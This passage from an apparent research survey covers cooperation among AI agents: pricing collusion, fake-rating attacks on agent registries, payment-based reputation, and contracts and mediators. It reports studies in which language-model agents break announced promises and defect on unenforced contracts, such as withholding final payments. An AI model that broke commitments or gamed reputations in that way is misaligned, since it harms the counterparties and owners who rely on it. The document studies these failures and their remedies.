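Some of the best evidence from real markets comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In an earlier version, Assad reported that profit margins in local markets with two stations rose by 28% if both adopted the software but did not change if only one did, as one would expect from collusion. However, there was no record of when stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred the dates from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Higher margins also don't show whether the programs were punishing price cuts or simply failing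 to compete. Customers pay more in either case, but the remedy may differ, since more exploration could fix a program that has failed to discover the benefits of a lower price.

### Reputation in agent marketplaces

AI agents already buy and sell services on blockchains, shared public ledgers that anyone can join. The ERC-8004 standard, launched in January 2026, lets agents register an identity and lets others rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) examined all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

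| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

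The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a new account. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, the typical agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from a common source. This evidence is indirect, and unrelated reviewers might also have the same source, so the true share of fakes could be lower. The largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks automated.

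The standard makes manipulation even easier by averaging ratings with almost no limit on how high or low each one can be. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a purchase. A median would keep one extreme rating from distorting the score, but a cheat with enough accounts could still supply most of the ratings, so limits on influence need to apply to each owner rather than each account.

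### Using payments as evidence

Payments may be harder to fake than ratings. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed a rating system based on 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million. To rate a supplier unfamiliar to a buyer, the system finds other customers of the buyer's existing suppliers and checks how much those customers pay the unfamiliar one. The existing suppliers play much the same role as the pre-trusted agents in EigenTrust.

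A cheat can still create fake customers and have them pay its own supplier, which costs it only transaction fees. But these customers count only if they also pay a supplier that the buyer already uses, and the cheat cannot get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the cheat's score can never exceed what it spends on these unrecoverable payments. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a related idea and limits how much trust each agent can pass to another.

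Ramji and colleagues simulated attacks on 813 buyers who had spent a total of $41,331. Under the team's best ranking method, putting a fake supplier at the top of every buyer's list cost the attacker $8,259, compared with $358 under a method that only counts shared customers. The two methods were about equally good at predicting which new supplier a buyer would choose. However, targeting only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, cost $291, so an attack on one rich customer could still be worthwhile.

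The system assumes that the suppliers a buyer already pays are not part of the attack. It also treats a payment as a sign of quality, even though the customer may have been disappointed. New suppliers stay unrated until someone who shares a supplier with the buyer tries them, which is another drawback of distrusting newcomers.

A bigger obstacle to reputation may be that few buyers return. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period Ramji and colleagues used for their ratings, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days, though some of the others may have switched to new accounts. A supplier that rarely sees a customer again has little reason to protect its reputation unless other buyers check its record.

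### A new agent behind an old name

Several proposals would tie each agent to an accountable owner. Reid and colleagues suggest letting other agents see when several identities belong to the same person or company, so that they can disregard multiple endorsements from one owner. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) would require a verified legal entity behind each agent, which makes new names harder to obtain. Both proposals address fake identities and whitewashing, although a company might still get round them by setting up subsidiaries.

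An agent's identity can remain uncertain even when its owner is known. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good record along with its name. An owner can also rewrite the file that describes what the agent does. Ramji and colleagues note that when several agents share one payment account, their histories become mixed, so one agent's good record could hide another's failures.

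An unannounced model update can also change an agent's behavior while its name and owner stay the same, as Affonso's comparison of successive model versions suggests. If registries attached a model version to every rating, customers could give less weight to ratings of older versions, much as they might after a change of owner. Customers would still need a way to check that the developer reported the version truthfully.

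## Which arrangements keep cooperation from decaying?

Agents can also adopt a cooperation mechanism, a change to the rules that makes cooperating the better choice for self-interested agents.

A promise alone does not keep cooperation from decaying, because the agent loses nothing by breaking it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier language models announce their moves in six one-shot games and then choose freely. The models departed from their announcements in about 57% of scenarios. Most models gave no sign in their reasoning that they knew they were breaking a promise. Some departures helped the other players, so the figure overstates how often the models cheated.

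Four mechanisms give agents a stronger reason to cooperate. Earlier sections covered the theory of repetition and reputation.

| Mechanism | Why cheating doesn't pay | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The cheat loses its partner's future cooperation | A partner that stays |
| Reputation | The cheat loses the cooperation of later partners | A record that others can see |
| Mediation | A mediator withholds cooperation from agents that stay out | A third party that everyone trusts to act for them |
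| Contracts | The cheat has to pay its partner | An enforcer that can find out what happened and collect |

### A contract for the donation game

Suppose the buyer and supplier sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays its partner a fine, F. If both defect, the fines cancel. Defecting saves c and costs F whatever the partner does, so cooperating is better when F > c. With b = 3, c = 1 and F = 1.5, the payoffs become:

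| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each agent now earns 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both want to sign because they can expect to earn 2 each with the contract and 0 without it. The discount factor γ does not appear in the condition, so the contract works even for impatient agents who meet only once.

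In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) use the same fine in an equivalent game. They also prove that in stochastic games where everyone can see the state and all the moves, and agents can propose any contract, every equilibrium with credible threats gives the group its highest possible total payoff. A contract takes effect only if all the agents accept it. In the river-cleaning game, for example, an agent that wants to eat apples can pay another for each square of river it cleans.

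The result guarantees a high total but not a fair split. In the donation game, a supplier that proposes the contract could add a signing fee of 1.9, and the buyer would still accept because 0.1 is better than nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues note that in their equilibria, the agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain.

### A mediator for the same game

A mediator makes moves for agents that delegate to it. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but if only one delegates, it will defect for that agent. The table shows the buyer's payoff.

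| | Supplier delegates | Supplier cooperates by itself | Supplier defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer delegates** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Buyer cooperates by itself** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Buyer defects by itself** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The buyer never earns less by delegating to the mediator than by defecting, and earns 2 more if the supplier delegates too. Nobody has to detect cheating or collect a fine. But the agents must give up real control. The supplier, for instance, would have to let the mediator decide which parts leave the factory.

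In a larger group, a mediator of this kind stops cooperating on everyone's behalf if even one agent does not delegate to it. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, point out that such punishment tends to hurt everyone. Their mediator instead looks for moves that help some of the agents that delegate without making any of them worse off. When it was wrong about what the agents wanted, the group's results fell only to about their level without a mediator, which is useful if agents' goals may change.

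### How language models use the four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four mechanisms on the same six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The models played with every combination of partners in the four kinds of game that Liu and colleagues used to test memory: the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the Trust Game.

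Under repetition and reputation, each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, and the models received a record of the last three rounds. Under reputation, they also changed partners every round. The simpler version of reputation gave them their current partner's recent games, and the fuller version added the recent games of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and they then played under the winning one.

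In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulated period in which more successful models replaced less successful ones.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
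| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Simpler reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts had the highest average, but their lead over mediation came mostly from the public goods game. The two were nearly equal in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the Trust Game. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was in their interest, and with three players it is more likely that at least one will refuse and undermine the arrangement for the others.

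In most settings, at least one proposed mediator or contract won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, so a weak model could benefit from a contract that a stronger one had written.

### Why selection helped

To simulate users who switch to whichever model earns more, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let the more successful ones spread for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this made things worse because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, earned the least and disappeared.

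With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperating usually earns more, so the same pressure favors cooperation. Models that defected or failed to delegate earned less and became less common, which left the remaining models with more cooperative partners. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o initially earned an average of 0.24, compared with 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning.

A model that exploits others can do well only while the models it exploits are common. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen at first averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 each player gets when all cooperate. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 each player gets when all defect. Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start of the simulation but the second-lowest by the end.

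Selection acted only on these six models, none of which was built to exploit the mechanisms. A score near 1 therefore doesn't show that cooperation would survive an agent designed to find loopholes in contracts.

### Why reputation did poorly

Reputation should have worked in theory, since Tewolde and colleagues prove that its fuller version can sustain full cooperation in all four games if another round is likely enough. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism they tested. Their proof for reputation assumes an unlimited record and a norm that everyone follows, under which refusing to cooperate with a cheat does not count as cheating. The models had a record of only three rounds and no agreed norm, so each judged its partners in its own way.

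The records also started badly because all the models except the Gemini ones defected between 50% and 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Models then defected in 80% to 100% of cases against a partner that had just defected. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In their reasoning, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of decisions, far more than under the other mechanisms.

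The models did slightly worse when they had information about earlier partners, even though it should help an agent tell a justified refusal from cheating. They may have struggled with the longer history, as the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments did, but the difference is small compared with the variation between games. The experiment is good evidence that showing agents each other's records is not enough, but it did not test giving them a shared norm for judging those records.

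Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single pairs. But the averages cover only four games, and the gap between repetition and mediation could easily be due to chance. The experiment also enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan automatically, so it shows that models can write and accept useful contracts, but not that they would keep them without enforcement.

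### Starting when nobody trusts anyone

Cooperation can also fail to start. If agents think that dealing with strangers is too risky, they avoid them and never gather the evidence that would let them trust anyone. In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara propose that agents begin with incentives and monitoring and relax them as trust grows.

Suppose careful work costs a parts supplier 2 and careless work costs it 1, and the supplier can earn 1 by refusing the job. Careful work always succeeds, but careless work succeeds 75% of the time, and the buyer sees only the result. Careless work saves the supplier 1 and adds a 25% chance of failure, so the supplier's pay for success must exceed its pay for failure by more than 1/0.25, or 4. The buyer could pay 3 for good parts and charge a little over 1 for bad ones. If careless work succeeded 90% of the time, the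 difference would have to exceed 10, so a buyer still paying 3 for good parts would have to charge over 7 for bad ones.

A buyer can write such a contract only if it knows how often each kind of work succeeds, which it can learn by monitoring. Monitoring also lets the buyer pay directly for careful work, so the supplier does not bear the risk of bad luck. Burnett and colleagues' buyers monitor a supplier when they expect the information to be worth more than the cost of monitoring. They can also count the supplier's reputation as part of its pay, since bad work now will lower the price it can ask next time.

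In the simulation, 40 buyers chose among 500 suppliers, and each agent had a 1% chance of being replaced at every step.

| What buyers could use | Average gain per interaction |
|---|---|
| Only a general estimate of each supplier's reliability | 1.8 |
| Contracts based on results, without monitoring | about 0 |
| The same contracts, with monitoring available | about 2.4 by the end |
| Contracts, monitoring and reputation | about 3.6 |

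Contracts without monitoring did worst because buyers never learned how each supplier's effort affected its results. Monitoring was common at first and then declined, but it never stopped, because new suppliers kept arriving. Burnett (2011), in *Trust assessment and decision-making in dynamic multi-agent systems*, adds a way to judge complete strangers, starting from how agents with similar visible features have behaved.

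The model assumes that suppliers report their costs truthfully and that someone enforces the payments. It also leaves out suppliers that behave well only until the monitoring stops, as Han and colleagues' exploiters do. A buyer that relaxes its checks should therefore still make some at random.

### How each mechanism copes with change

The mechanisms fail under different conditions, so the best choice depends on which changes are likely.

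| | One round with very high stakes | Turnover | Hidden actions | Unforeseen events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Fails if the temptation is worth more than future cooperation | Fails if partners leave too often | Agents punish innocent partners | Agents can adjust each round, if they agree on how |
| Reputation | Fails for the same reason | Works if records stay with agents | Observers disagree | Observers may disagree about excuses |
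| Mediation | Works | Works if newcomers delegate | Works if the mediator controls the action | The mediator may follow an outdated plan |
| Contracts | Works if the fine is large enough and the agent can pay it | Works while the contract binds both sides | Needs larger fines | The terms may be missing or harmful |

In the earlier example, where some orders were ten times the usual size, the temptation to save 10 on a large order ended all cooperation. A fine of one and a half times c solves the problem because it rises to 15 on the large order, more than the 10 the agent would save. The mediator needs no adjustment, because an agent that stays out gets 0 in the same round instead of the 20 it could have had.

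A fine deters only agents that can pay it. A supplier with assets of 8 can lose at most 8, so it would still cheat to save 10, and the buyer would need a deposit or a guarantor.

Hidden actions make contracts more expensive. Suppose the enforcer catches a defector with probability p and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability e. Defecting then raises an agent's expected fine by (p − e)F, so the fine deters it if

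F > c/(p − e).

With c = 1, a perfect enforcer needs a fine of just over 1. An enforcer that catches half of all defections and wrongly fines a tenth of cooperators needs a fine of more than 2.5. If an enforcer fines cooperators as often as defectors, no fine will work.

Agents can avoid some of these problems by sharing their payoffs, since the enforcer then has to see only what each agent earned. Suppose each agent keeps a share s of its own payoff and gives the rest to its partner. Cooperating costs the agent sc and brings back (1 − s)b, so it is the better choice if

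s < b/(b + c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, each agent can keep up to three quarters of its own reward. Because the agreement does not have to list forbidden actions, it can also work in some situations that nobody foresaw. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies this kind of measure to games whose state changes.

Agents in some large groups must share more of their payoffs to sustain cooperation. In a public goods game with k members and a multiplier of r, each agent must keep less than r/k of its payoff. With 100 members and a multiplier of 2, each must give away more than 98%. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) explains that the share they must give away depends on how the agents affect one another, and that some large groups need no more sharing than small ones.

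The length of agents' commitments also affects whether cooperation lasts. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a mediator learns alongside the agents, and every k steps each agent decides whether to delegate to it for the next k steps. A long commitment would keep an agent from leaving when it is strongly tempted to defect, but it would also bind the agent to the mediator even if the mediator's plan no longer suited the conditions.

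### When the contract leaves something out

An incomplete contract does not specify what the agents should do in some situations. Most real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything and writing more clauses takes effort.

Gaps in a contract can cause trouble even if nothing unexpected happens. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board of coloured squares. Each move used a chip of the right colour, and players often needed chips from each other. When they could only promise to use their chips for each other's later moves, they broke 32% of promises on average, from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Contracts enforced by a program raised the pair's total score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

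On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, contracts covered only about 1.3 moves per player, so the players still had to trade. Both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract in code, and only 46% with a contract in ordinary language. Players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer than half as many further arrangements, and when they refused one, they nearly always cited the contract. An incomplete contract can therefore do harm if agents treat it as complete.

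The rules did not change during these games, and Wyse and colleagues warn that precise contracts may do less well in volatile conditions. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests in which conditions change after the agents have signed. A customer and a caterer negotiate a contract and then carry it out over 11 weeks, while ingredient prices change, food spoils and some deliveries go missing. Only the caterer sees these events.

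Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When conditions were stable, their contracts were close to the best possible. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings produced deals that benefited both sides on average, and in the other, seven did. The models added clauses for contingencies, such as carrying a missed delivery over to the next week, only when told to, and these clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

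The bigger problem was that nobody enforced the contracts. In a separate test, each model faced a rule-based partner that kept its side of the contract as long as the model did.

| Model | Games in which it broke the contract first, as the caterer |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% |
| A program designed to comply | 3% |

As the customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. Theory predicts this when players know which round is last. One Claude caterer delivered reliably until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then stopped.

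The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet as when they were hard, so changing conditions do not explain most of these breaches. Forbidding the models to break a contract first, or telling them that they would deal with the partner again, lowered breach rates to between 3% and 13%. With these instructions the models also earned less, and as caterers they earned considerably less than the program designed to comply. An agent's owner may therefore be tempted to leave them out.

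### Firm terms or renegotiation

Agents that cannot foresee every event might agree to renegotiate when an unforeseen one occurs. But renegotiation can remove the protection that made the contract worth signing.

In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) study a seller that can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one buyer. Adapting it raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but the machine is worth nothing to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller will accept because it has no better choice. A seller that foresees this does not adapt the machine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

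Giving the buyer an option to purchase the machine for $15,000 solves the problem if the machine can't be sold any other way. The buyer will use the option only if the machine is worth more than $15,000, so the seller adapts the machine and earns $7,000. If the buyer can let the option lapse and make its own offer, the seller is no better protected than without the option.

| Terms | People who adapted | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol |
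|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option open to renegotiation | 67.2% | 0% |
| Firm option | 90.9% | 100% |

The figures for people come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, so the conditions were not identical. They suggest that people feel partly bound by an agreed price even when they could ignore it, but the agreed price had no such effect on the models. Removing the instruction to maximise profit, or the statement that the deal was a one-off, made no difference. When Yao and colleagues asked buyers directly, the buyers offered at most $1,000 for the adapted machine, except that Claude sometimes offered more if it had a history with the seller.

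Bargaining power explains much of this. When the seller could name the price and there was no contract, every seller adapted the machine, because it could ask for nearly the full $22,000. With the renegotiable option, no seller with this power adapted it. The buyer could insist on paying only $15,000 for an adapted machine, so the seller earned more by leaving it unadapted and asking for about $10,000.

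Nothing unexpected happens in this game, which favours firm terms. Suppose instead that, with probability u, an event after the investment lowers the adapted machine's value to $12,000. The buyer will not pay $15,000, and the firm option rules out any other sale, so the $8,000 is wasted. In thousands of dollars, the pair's expected gain is

14(1 − u) − 8u = 14 − 22u.

With the renegotiable option, the seller does not adapt the machine and the pair gain 10. The firm option is therefore better for the pair only if u is below about 18%. But with the firm option, the seller adapts the machine whenever u is below about 47%, because it expects a profit. When u is between about 18% and 47%, the firm option therefore encourages an investment that the pair would be better off without.

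A clause that lowers the price to $11,000 if the event occurs would save the sale, and the firm option would then be better for the pair for u up to 40%. But the agents would have to anticipate the event and be able to prove it happened.
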